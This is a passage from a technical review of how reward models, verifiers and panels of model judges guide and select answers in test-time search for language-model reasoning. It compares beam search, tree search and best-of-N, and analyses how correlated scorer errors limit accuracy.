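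Wang, Zhou and colleagues also trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on their data, but only to score finished answers. Using it to guide the search as well raised accuracy from 40.6% to 42.3%. With each of two existing 7-billion-parameter PRMs, adding guidance raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, probably because those PRMs had been trained on much shorter solutions.

### A reward learned during reinforcement learning

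Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reward Function for RL is Your Best PRM for Search*, take a scorer from the training of the policy. During reinforcement learning, a second network called a discriminator learns to distinguish stored correct solutions from the policy's current output. If D is the discriminator's probability that a step comes from a correct solution, the score of the step is

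log(D / (1 − D))

A step with D = 0.5 scores 0, and one with D = 0.9 scores 2.2.

A short calculation shows why this score could guide a search. Suppose the stored solutions are the current policy's own correct answers. A prefix x then appears among them V(x)/V(question) times as often as in the policy's ordinary output, where V is the value. The best-fitting discriminator therefore gives

D / (1 − D) = V(x) / V(question)

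In the earlier algebra example, the question had a value of 0.4 and the prefix that solved each factor had a value of 0.75, so the ratio is 1.9. For any one question, the score ranks prefixes exactly as the value does, and it ranks correct finished answers above wrong ones. In practice the match is approximate, because some stored solutions come from earlier versions of the policy. The ratio also depends on the policy, whereas Jin and colleagues present their reward as independent of the policy and reuse it with other policies.

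Most of their numbers test the scorer only as a judge. In best-of-64 on three mathematics benchmarks with four policies, it was 2.4 points more accurate than the Math-Shepherd PRM and 1.4 points more accurate than an implicit PRM. They also compared their whole system with PRIME, a similar method, after training both from the same base model:

| System | Policy alone | Best-of-64 with the system's own scorer |
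|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 50.2% | 55.6% |
| Jin and colleagues | 55.3% | 61.3% |

The final difference is 5.7 points, but the policies alone already differed by 5.1. The scorers' contributions were therefore nearly the same.

Jin and colleagues ran beam search and MCTS using the scorer as both reward and value function. On two benchmarks, both searches improved as the number of finished answers grew, and both did better than a majority vote over the same number of answers. Comparing at equal numbers of answers favours guided search, because it generates more text for each one. They also tested several ways to choose the answer in best-of-64. Returning the single top-scored solution was the worst, and adding up the scores of all solutions that reached the same answer was among the best, which agrees with the experiments on block-wise search.

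### When a larger budget lowers accuracy

Snell and colleagues' beam search used one scorer as both reward and value function. It consistently beat best-of-N on moderately hard questions. On the easiest questions, its accuracy fell as the budget grew, while best-of-N's did not. This fits their explanation that beam search exploits the scorer's errors. A policy usually answers an easy question correctly without help, so a stronger search can add little and has more chances to find a wrong answer that the scorer overrates. When they chose the search method according to difficulty, they roughly matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation.

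A fall in accuracy doesn't always mean that the scorer needs replacing. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, followed the set-up of TS-LLM and gave its AlphaZero-style search a much larger budget. They then changed how the search selects steps but kept the same value network:

| Task and budget in tokens | AlphaZero-style search | New selection rule |
|---|---|---|
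| GSM8K, 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| GSM8K, 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| GSM8K, 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Game of 24, 200–2,000 | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Game of 24, 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Game of 24, 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% | 85.3% |

The failed searches had spent most of their visits on a few branches near the root. The new rule, called sequential halving, spreads the visits more evenly. With eight candidate steps and 24 visits, the program first visits each candidate once and drops the worse half. It then visits each of the four survivors twice, drops two, and visits each of the last two four times. This keeps an early overestimate from using up all the visits. The method also adds random Gumbel noise to the first ranking so that the candidates vary. Removing sequential halving lowered the GSM8K score by 4.7 points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7.

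The drop is clear on GSM8K, but on the Game of 24 it is small compared with the variation between settings. Each search returns the one answer it reaches, without a final judge choosing among several. Ugadiarov and colleagues score finished answers inside the tree with what they call the environment reward, but they don't specify whether it comes from a learned model or the answer key. If it comes from the answer key, the search had better information than a shared scorer could provide.

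Newer policies show similar declines. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy fell sharply for the reasoning models R1 and QwQ-32B once the beam was wider than two. This decline doesn't by itself show that a reward model was faulty, because beam search can also rank text by the policy's own probabilities. According to *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026), earlier studies had shown that search can help, but not when it stops helping.

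### Correct paths that the guide discards

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares repeated sampling with beam search guided by either the outcome-supervised value model (OVM) described earlier or a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. The policies were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. The main results measure coverage, so they don't involve a final judge to pick an answer.

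Guided search scored higher when each method produced one answer but lower when each produced 32. On GSM8K, PRM-guided search went from more than 20 points ahead with one answer to about 5 behind with 32, and OVM-guided search was about 10 behind with 32. On MATH, OVM-guided search lost its lead at four answers and was about 20 points behind at 32, while PRM-guided search was almost 30 behind at 32.

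The comparison favors beam search. Beam search generates eight candidates for every path it keeps, so producing 32 answers takes roughly eight times as much text as sampling them directly. It still did worse at large budgets, and part of its lead with one answer must come from the extra text.

Yu, Li and Wang also trained policies and scorers without the level 4 or level 5 problems of MATH, and then tested them on the missing level. The table gives the coverage of guided search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath:

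| Problems | OVM, 1 answer | OVM, 32 answers | PRM, 1 answer | PRM, 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 4, absent from training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With 32 answers, guided search fell further behind on every unfamiliar level, especially with the OVM. The policy had not trained on these problems either, so the scorer can't be the only cause of the extra loss.

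Snell and colleagues found beam search harmful on easy questions and helpful on harder ones. Their finding is compatible with the results above because they measured the accuracy of the chosen answer, not coverage. On a hard question, 32 independent samples may include one correct answer that raises coverage, but an imperfect scorer will often fail to choose it. On an easy question, both methods nearly always produce a correct answer, so coverage hardly changes even if the scorer picks a wrong one. A loss of coverage matters most when the program has an exact final check, such as a proof checker. With a shared scorer, some of the lost answers would not have been chosen even if the search had kept them.

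To find out why guided searches failed, Yu, Li and Wang completed each candidate prefix several times and called a prefix valid if any completion was correct. They blamed a failure on selection when the search had generated valid prefixes but kept none. Across six combinations of policy and benchmark, selection accounted for 77% to 89% of the failures of OVM-guided search. Failures were most common where valid prefixes were rare, as Joo and Klabjan's bound predicts.

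These percentages probably overstate how many failures the scorer caused. On MATH, the program kept eight of 64 candidates, and each candidate got 16 test completions. Suppose all 64 prefixes are equally poor, and each completion has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. Then there is a 52% chance that at least one of the 56 discarded prefixes has a successful completion while none of the eight kept prefixes does. The analysis would count this as a selection failure, although no scorer could have chosen better.

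A separate test of the first selection doesn't depend on this way of attributing errors. As the number of candidates grew to 256, more problems had at least one valid candidate, but the scorer's success at keeping one improved only slightly, levelled off or fell. Keeping 16 prefixes narrowed but did not close the gap between the scorer and a perfect selector.

Yu, Li and Wang then tried two ways of relying less on the prefix scores. The first samples the surviving prefixes at random, giving higher scores a better chance. A temperature setting controls how strong this preference is. The second completes each prefix once and mixes the score of the finished answer with the score of the prefix. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the program kept at least one valid prefix:

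| Change to the selection | GSM8K | MATH | Unseen level 4 | Unseen level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, temperature 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Random sampling, temperature 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| Half prefix score, half finished-answer score | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| Finished-answer score only | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

If the scores lie between 0 and 1, a temperature of 10 makes the best-scored candidate at most 11% more likely to be drawn than the worst, so selection is almost random. It still kept a valid prefix more often than taking the eight top-scored candidates did. The measure favours variety because one valid prefix among the eight is enough, and top-scored prefixes tend to resemble one another. Yu, Li and Wang tested single selections rather than whole searches, so the gains may not carry over to final accuracy.

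The second method uses the same scorer to score the finished answer. The last row therefore compares the scorer's scores for prefixes with its scores for their completions. The completion scores were more useful on all four sets, even though the scorer's training target was correct for both prefixes and finished answers.

### One scorer with and without guidance

Cinquin and colleagues used the same PRM in all the searches compared earlier, where best-of-8 had the highest accuracy. Beam search and MCTS were not significantly worse, but guiding the search did not improve accuracy and used considerably more tokens.

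The results also depend on how much each method relied on the prefix scores. Best-of-8 and MCTS relied on the scores of finished answers. Methods that always took the step with the highest PRM score were significantly less accurate than best-of-8. Raising the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 changed the accuracy of greedy search from 71.6% to 71.2%.

Cinquin and colleagues designed another method to search harder for high scores. It models the PRM scores of possible next steps and keeps sampling as long as the expected improvement exceeds a penalty for each sample. The method reached 70.5% with a fixed penalty and 71.4% with one that allowed more exploration early on. The policy's eight samples included a correct answer for 79.8% of the problems, so better choices were available. The PRM's scores also predicted correctness less well on problems unlike those in GSM8K and MATH, on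 which it had trained.

### The missing comparison

These experiments test guiding the search and choosing the final answer in many ways, but they hardly test whether using one scorer for both matters. To test that, researchers would have to keep the search the same and use a different scorer to choose the final answer.

The closest design is in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares ordinary beam search, where the guiding scorer also chooses the answer, with a version that takes a majority vote among the completed beams. The two versions search the same way and differ only in how they choose the final answer. However, voting both removes the shared scorer and takes agreement between answers into account, so either change could explain a better result.

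Their comparison also includes a version of sequential Monte Carlo in which a predictor of later success guides the search and a separate scorer of step correctness acts as the judge. This changes the search as well as the judge. The two scorers also probably share many errors, because both started from the same 7-billion-parameter PRM, and Fadeeva and colleagues adapted only the last four of its 28 layers to make the predictor.

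Fadeeva and colleagues' own method uses both scorers to guide the search, but neither to choose the final answer. The policy proposes a next step, and the program accepts it with a probability that rises with both scores. After five rejections, the program picks one of the rejected steps at random, favouring those with higher scores. It writes several answers this way and takes an unweighted majority vote. Across five benchmarks, the method had a higher average accuracy than the baselines, which included both beam searches. Because the method changes how steps are selected as well as how the final answer is chosen, this result also doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost when one scorer both guides the search and chooses the answer.

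A clean test needs two separately trained scorers, A and B, and all four ways of assigning the two roles. Suppose the accuracies are:

| | A judges | B judges |
|---|---|---|
| A guides | 60% | 61% |
| B guides | 59% | 56% |

Replacing A with B as the judge in A's search gains only one point, but that gain also reflects the difference in quality between A and B. The two searches with a shared scorer average 58%, and the two with separate scorers average 60%. Each scorer guides once and judges once in both averages, so its general quality cancels out, and the two-point difference is the loss from sharing. The same four searches could also show how much sharing inflates the estimates if the researchers recorded the winners' scores and compared them with how often the winners were correct.

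## When does a second scorer correct the first?

A second scorer corrects the first to the extent that the two make different mistakes. If both have the same error variance σ² and their errors on a candidate have correlation ρ, the average of their scores has an error variance of

σ²(1 + ρ)/2

In the earlier example with 16 candidates, where the true rewards and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, choosing by the average gives these results:

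| Error correlation | Error variance of the average | Winner's expected truth | Winner's average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The best of the 16 candidates has an expected true reward of 1.77, so adding even an independent second scorer closes only a little over a third of the gap between the first scorer's choice and the best candidate. Some overestimate remains because both scores influenced the choice, unlike in a double estimator.

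Further scorers with the same correlation help less and less. The average of n scores has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, which never falls below ρσ². With ρ = 0.5, an unlimited number of scorers does no better than two independent ones. Researchers often convert a panel of n scorers into an effective number of independent ones,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which approaches 1/ρ as n grows.

Averaging in a much noisier second scorer can make the choice worse. If the two scorers' errors are independent, a plain average improves on the first scorer only if the second's error standard deviation is less than 1.73 times the first's. If the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the limit falls to 1.30 times. Giving the noisier scorer less weight avoids the problem, but developers need labelled examples to tell which scorer is noisier.

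### A ceiling on accepted answers

Many second scorers only accept or reject. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives how often a program returns a correct answer if it picks at random among the answers that a verifier accepts. Let p be the chance that a sampled answer is correct, τ the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A sample is then both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). With N samples, the chance of returning a correct answer is

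(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, which doesn't depend on N. The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as N grows. Accuracy therefore can't exceed the verifier's precision, however large N is.

Suppose that 30% of the policy's answers are correct and that the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then a is 0.27, s is 0.34, and the ceiling is 79%. The program succeeds 27% of the time with one sample, 64% with four, and 79% with sixteen. Coverage at sixteen samples is 99.7%, so nearly all the remaining failures come from the verifier.

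Now add a second verifier with the same error rates, and let the program return only answers that both accept:

| Second verifier | Correct answers accepted by both | Wrong answers accepted by both | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the first one's verdicts | 90% | 10% | 79% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers that passed the first | 81% | 5% | 87% |
| Errs independently | 81% | 1% | 97% |

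Requiring both verifiers to approve works for the final choice, because the program can keep sampling until something passes, but it doesn't work for pruning. If a verifier checks a sound path at each of ten steps, with an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it each time, the path survives 35% of the time. With two independent verifiers, it survives 12% of the time if both must approve and 90% if either approval is enough. A second scorer can therefore correct wrong rejections during the search if either approval is enough, and wrong acceptances at the end if both are required.

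The formula applies to one problem at a time, and averaging p over problems first overestimates coverage. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. The measured coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

### When more judges lower precision

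A program can also use the majority verdict of several judges. According to Iyengar, this lowers the ceiling exactly when it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

In one of the paper's examples, 40% of the answers are correct. Judges always accept 90% of the correct answers and always reject the other 10%. Of the wrong answers, 60% are plausible and pass 75% of the time, while the others pass 5% of the time. A single judgment accepts 47% of the wrong answers, which puts the ceiling at 56%. A majority vote over very many judgments accepts all the plausible wrong answers and rejects the others, so it accepts 60% of the wrong answers and the ceiling falls to 50%.

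If each correct answer instead passes 60% of the time, a majority vote over many judgments accepts every correct answer. This raises the ceiling from 46% to 53%, even though the vote still accepts more wrong answers than a single judgment does.

Iyengar tested the condition with eight language-model judges and answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The questions came from MATH-500 and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each judgment came from a randomly chosen judge:

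| Nine judgments compared with one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Effect on the ceiling | Lower on 61% of problems | Higher on 86% of problems |
| Average ceiling | About 72% either way | From 57% to 64% |
| Accuracy with 64 candidates | Almost unchanged | + 4.8 points |

On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote accepts them too. On GPQA, the vote removed a quarter of the wrong acceptances. Extra judgments on MATH-500 did not help, but they did very little harm apart from using up budget. When a judgment used as much of the budget as a new answer, always collecting nine judgments scored 1.7 points lower on MATH-500 and 3.8 points lower on GPQA than the best use of the budget.

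Weaver, which merges the outputs of many weak verifiers into one score, did better than selection by judges on MATH-500 but worse than a single judgment on GPQA. Its top-ranked answers were correct on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, they were correct on about 43% of problems, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judgment. A developer can't tell in advance which combination will work, and needs to test them on a labelled sample from the actual task.

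### How many mistakes models share

Iyengar's eight judges are not unusual. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% by chance) and 42% of the time on another (about 13% by chance). Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company, architecture and size.

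A judge that would have given the same wrong answer as the model it is grading marks that answer as correct. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges grade 39 models without an answer key. They measured the similarity of two models by how much more often their answers agreed than their accuracies would predict. Judges gave higher grades to models similar to themselves, and the correlation between grades and similarity remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

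A whole panel of model judges is worth only a few independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. Unanimous verdicts were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of this quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, and its best member reached 71.8% alone. On another dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the correct label and deliberately included sentences that divide people, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But when the task was to choose the better of two answers, the judges were still worth only 2.0 independent ones.

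Even accurate judges tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers from the RewardBench benchmark. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across all six frontier models in the study, judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company.

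Frontier judges shared far fewer errors with five small open models than with each other, and the average correlation was 0.07. Part of this gap follows from the difference in error rates. If one judge errs on 11% of pairs and another on 34%, the correlation between their errors can't exceed about 0.49, even if the weaker judge misses everything the stronger one misses. A weak judge also has less to contribute. The mixed panel of eleven had twice the effective number of judges that the six frontier judges had, but its majority vote was only slightly more accurate, at 91.5% against 90.0%. GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%.

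### Why reward-model ensembles help only partly

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained several reward models and combined their scores in three ways: averaging them, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed. In best-of-N with up to 12,500 candidates, the last two methods prevented the decline in true quality that a single scorer can cause. Averaging did not fully prevent it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model supplied the true rewards.

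Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained their scorers on human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained the same model five times, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each version read. They then fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, producing 25 scorers that were about equally accurate on familiar answers. But when one scorer picked the best of N answers, scorers that shared its pretraining rated its picks higher than the other scorers did.

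Preference data covers only some kinds of answer, so many scoring rules fit it equally well. Pretraining affects which of those rules a scorer follows on unfamiliar answers. Scorers with the same pretraining therefore tend to make the same errors on unfamiliar answers, where a search is most likely to find them. In a summarization task, summaries chosen by an ensemble of scorers with different pretraining seeds beat the original policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% when only the fine-tuning seeds differed and 85.3% for a single scorer.

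Pretraining scorers differently doesn't remove errors that come from their shared preference data. When Eisenstein and colleagues used their ensembles as rewards in reinforcement learning, about half of an assistant's answers were lists, compared with 8% in the preference data, and summaries doubled in length. Every member of the ensemble gave high scores to these habits, so penalizing disagreement could not discourage them. Reinforcement learning usually pushes a policy further than best-of-N does, but a deep search for high scores could find the same weaknesses.

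### Choosing a second opinion

The more two scorers have in common, the more errors they are likely to share. This gives a rough order, from the least independent second opinion to the most:

| Second opinion | What it still shares with the first |
|---|---|
| The same model with another prompt | Everything the model has learned |
| The same base model trained with another seed | Pretraining, training data and method |
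| The same base model trained on other data | Pretraining |
| A model from another family | Much public text and similar training methods |
| Running the program or checking a formal proof | The statement of what counts as correct |

The evidence supports most of this order, but correlations from different tasks aren't comparable, so only differences within a study count as evidence. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product labels with 21 judges, each a combination of model and prompt. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and all 21 judges together were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The paper concludes that adding a new prompt helps little compared with adding a new model family.

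Hossain and colleagues found a less regular pattern. On one dataset, the correlation was 0.19 higher within a family than across families, but on RewardBench it was 0.08 lower. They also trained two judges from the same Qwen model, differing only in seed. These judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and the second judge added only 0.11 to the panel's effective number.

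Fewer studies have directly tested the effect of changing the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate parts of the preference data, then used one to train a policy and the other to measure the result. The models' scores diverged as the policy changed, so the second model revealed some of the first's overestimation, but probably not all of it, because both had the same pretraining.

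The policy matters too, because a scorer built on the same model may share the mistake that produced the answer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without revealing which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each error was, every model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. At those odds, a model that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 37% and 68% of its own.

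Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models as solvers and verifiers on nine benchmarks in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They measured the benefit of verification as the verifier's precision minus the solver's accuracy, or a/s − p in Iyengar's notation. The benefit was smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when the verifier was another model from the same family, and largest when it came from a different family. Shared errors may explain only part of this pattern, because Qwen3 models already checked their work in 96% of their solutions, which left fewer errors for another check by the same model to find.

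### Tests and proof checkers

Running a program's tests provides a check that doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks. Tests cover only some inputs, though, so wrong programs can pass them. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that such false positives cap accuracy however many programs the policy writes. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten. They also found that more accurate models had higher false-positive rates, meaning that a larger share of their wrong programs passed.

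Iyengar confirmed this pattern using more thorough test suites as the standard of correctness. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, the ordinary tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and false-positive rate was 0.97. This was a reanalysis of programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released. Iyengar found the same order on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, but with only three models.

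*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect for language-model judges, which had more trouble detecting the errors of strong models. A strong model's mistakes are more often confined to unusual cases or subtle steps.

A strong model can have a higher ceiling than a weak one despite a higher false-positive rate, because it writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, while a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. If every correct program passes, the strong model's ceiling is 97% and the weak model's is 88%. Even with more sampling, the weak model can't reach the 90% accuracy that the strong model gets in a single attempt.

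Learned scorers have an adjustable threshold, which pass-or-fail tests lack. Iyengar found that, for 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter policy passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter policy. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each policy so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this was true for only 9 reward models. A developer who replaces the policy should therefore measure the scorer's error rates again.

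Tests are also less independent when the same model writes both the program and the tests. If it has misread the task, the tests may require the same wrong behaviour. Formal proof checking has a similar weakness. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every inference by fixed rules, so it rejects plausible but invalid steps. But a person or model has to translate the question into formal language, and the proof assistant will also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. If the statement is right, the checker provides the exact reward that the strongest guarantees for guided sampling require.

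### Two stages of judging in an olympiad system

Without a proof checker, developers can still vary the judging between the search and the final choice. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, did this in an NVIDIA system for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) that writes and checks its proofs in ordinary language. It uses three versions of the Nemotron 3 Ultra model: the general release, one fine-tuned on proofs and one trained further by reinforcement learning. All three write proofs. In each round, verifiers score the proofs and criticise them, and the models revise the most promising ones. A separate stage then chooses what to submit:

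| | During the search | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Judge whether the proof is correct and explain its faults | Identify the milestones of a full solution and grade what the proof establishes |
| Scale | 0, 0.5 or 1 | 0 to 7 |
| Judging models | The two specialised versions | All three versions |
| Judgments per proof | 16 | 48 |
| Rule | Accept only if all 16 scores are 1 | Submit the proof with the highest average |

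The final stage separates useful criticism from grading. It also judges the proofs afresh, so lucky scores from the search don't carry over. Systematic errors in the models still can, because the three versions have the same pretraining and two of them judge in both stages. The final stage receives at most three proofs, one from each version, so it can't recover a better proof that the search ranked too low. The main experiments vary the models and the acceptance rule but not the final prompt, so they don't measure how much the new prompt helps.

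They do measure the benefit of a second model during the search. Moshkov and colleagues compared the verdicts on 300 proofs with those of an outside jury, which consisted of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Judges that must all accept | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned version | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuned version and general release | 3.4% | 75.6% |
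| Fine-tuned and reinforcement-learning versions | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| All three | 1.1% | 82.9% |

The reinforcement-learning version rejected six of the eight wrong proofs that the fine-tuned version had accepted. The general release rejected only two, because it accepts most proofs that look reasonable. The submitted system's rule rejects four out of five correct proofs, but this does limited harm because a rejected proof stays in the pool for revision, whereas a wrong acceptance can end the search.

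At the 2026 olympiad, the system scored 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Its search verifier and the outside jury had both estimated about 32. The difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to a blind spot that the models share. However, if both estimates included full marks for the four solved problems, they included only about four of the fourteen points available for Problems 3 and 6. In that case, both scorers rated these two proofs as poor, but still about two points too high in total.

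One proof from the development problems is a clearer case of shared error. All three Nemotron versions judged it eight times each and gave it full marks every time, but the argument relied on an invalid symmetry, and a counterexample refuted its conclusion. The outside jury gave it 0. The Nemotron judgments used the search prompt, while the jury used other companies' models and the final-selection prompt, so either the different models or the different prompt could explain why the jury's score reflected the mistake.

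## What can be done with only one scorer?

A developer may have no second scorer good enough to help, or no budget to run one. A program can still change how much depends on each score by avoiding filling the beam with near-copies, choosing less aggressively among finished answers, keeping randomly chosen prefixes, or taking a vote among the answers. Apart from voting, these methods add no new evidence about which answers are right, so they can limit the damage from a wrong score but can't correct it.

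### Keeping prefixes that differ

When a scorer overrates several prefixes because of the same error, those prefixes can fill the beam. Joo and Klabjan designed their selection rule, maximin, for this case. A neural scorer turns each prefix into a long list of numbers and calculates the score from that list. Prefixes with similar lists get similar scores, so if the scorer overrates one, it probably overrates the others too. Joo and Klabjan measure the similarity of two prefixes on a scale from 0 to 1, using the angle between their lists.

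To keep a fixed number of prefixes, the program looks for the set with the largest

sᵀq − B√(qᵀKq)

The vector q has a 1 for each kept prefix and a 0 for each dropped one, so sᵀq is the total score of the kept prefixes. K is the table of similarities between prefixes, and qᵀKq adds up the similarities of all the kept prefixes to one another and to themselves. B limits how large and how abrupt the scorer's errors can be. If the errors stay within that limit, the subtracted term is exactly the largest total error the set could have, so the rule picks the set with the highest worst-case total value.

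For two prefixes with similarity k, the square root is √(2 + 2k). Suppose prefixes P, Q and R score 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70. P and Q are near-copies, while R takes a different approach:

| Pair kept | Total score | Similarity | Largest total error, B = 0.3 | Worst-case total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 1.58 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| P and R | 1.50 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 1.06 |

Ordinary beam search keeps P and Q. Maximin selection keeps P and R for any B above 0.17.

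If the program keeps only one candidate, the square root is always 1 and every candidate gets the same penalty. The rule therefore can't change a greedy search or the choice of a single final answer. It also misses errors shared by prefixes that look different, such as two solutions that misread the question in the same way but use different methods.

Joo and Klabjan tested the rule with two small policies and budgets of 16 and 64 parallel solutions. The table shows the change in accuracy from ordinary beam search with the same PRM, in percentage points. The last column averages the relative gains over the four sets of problems:

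| Policy and budget | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | +1.5 | +4.4 | +7.8 | +2.3 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | +1.8 | +2.2 | +1.1 | 0 | 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | +0.9 | +0.6 | +4.5 | 0 | 26% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | −0.2 | +3.8 | +1.1 | +1.1 | 9% |

The paper reports average relative improvements of 17–35%, but its published accuracies give the smaller figures in the last column. Most of the relative gain comes from the AIME sets, which have 30 problems each and very low scores, so a rise from 4.4% to 8.9% doubles the accuracy. Maximin selection had the best accuracy of the methods tested in 14 of the 16 settings, including four ties. The gains on MATH-500 are the best evidence that it helps, and they required only 0.27% more running time.

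B is hard to set. If developers know the true values of some prefixes, they can calculate the smallest B that would explain the scorer's errors. Joo and Klabjan didn't have true values, so they based B on how much the scores varied within a solution. Their method reached 79% accuracy on 100 MATH-500 problems, compared with 76% for ordinary beam search. Fixed values of B from 0.03 to 1 gave between 71% and 78%, so a badly chosen B can lead to lower accuracy than using no penalty.

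### Choosing less aggressively among finished answers

In best-of-N, raising N finds better answers but also rarer scoring errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the loss from these errors can grow as √(N·ε²), where ε² is the scorer's average squared error on the policy's answers. To see why, suppose the scorer is exact except on one answer in N, which it overrates by e. Its average squared error is e²/N, so e = √(N·ε²). A sample of N candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one such answer. With ε = 0.01, the scorer could therefore overrate one answer in 100 by 0.1, or one answer in 10,000 by 1.

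Their remedy, called inference-time pessimism, limits how much a high score can raise an answer's probability. The program gives each candidate the weight

max(0, (score − λ)/β)

where β sets the degree of caution and the program chooses λ so that the weights average 1. It then goes through the candidates, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. If four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, a β of 0.3 gives λ = 0.2 and aims to return them with probabilities of 58%, 33%, 8% and 0%.

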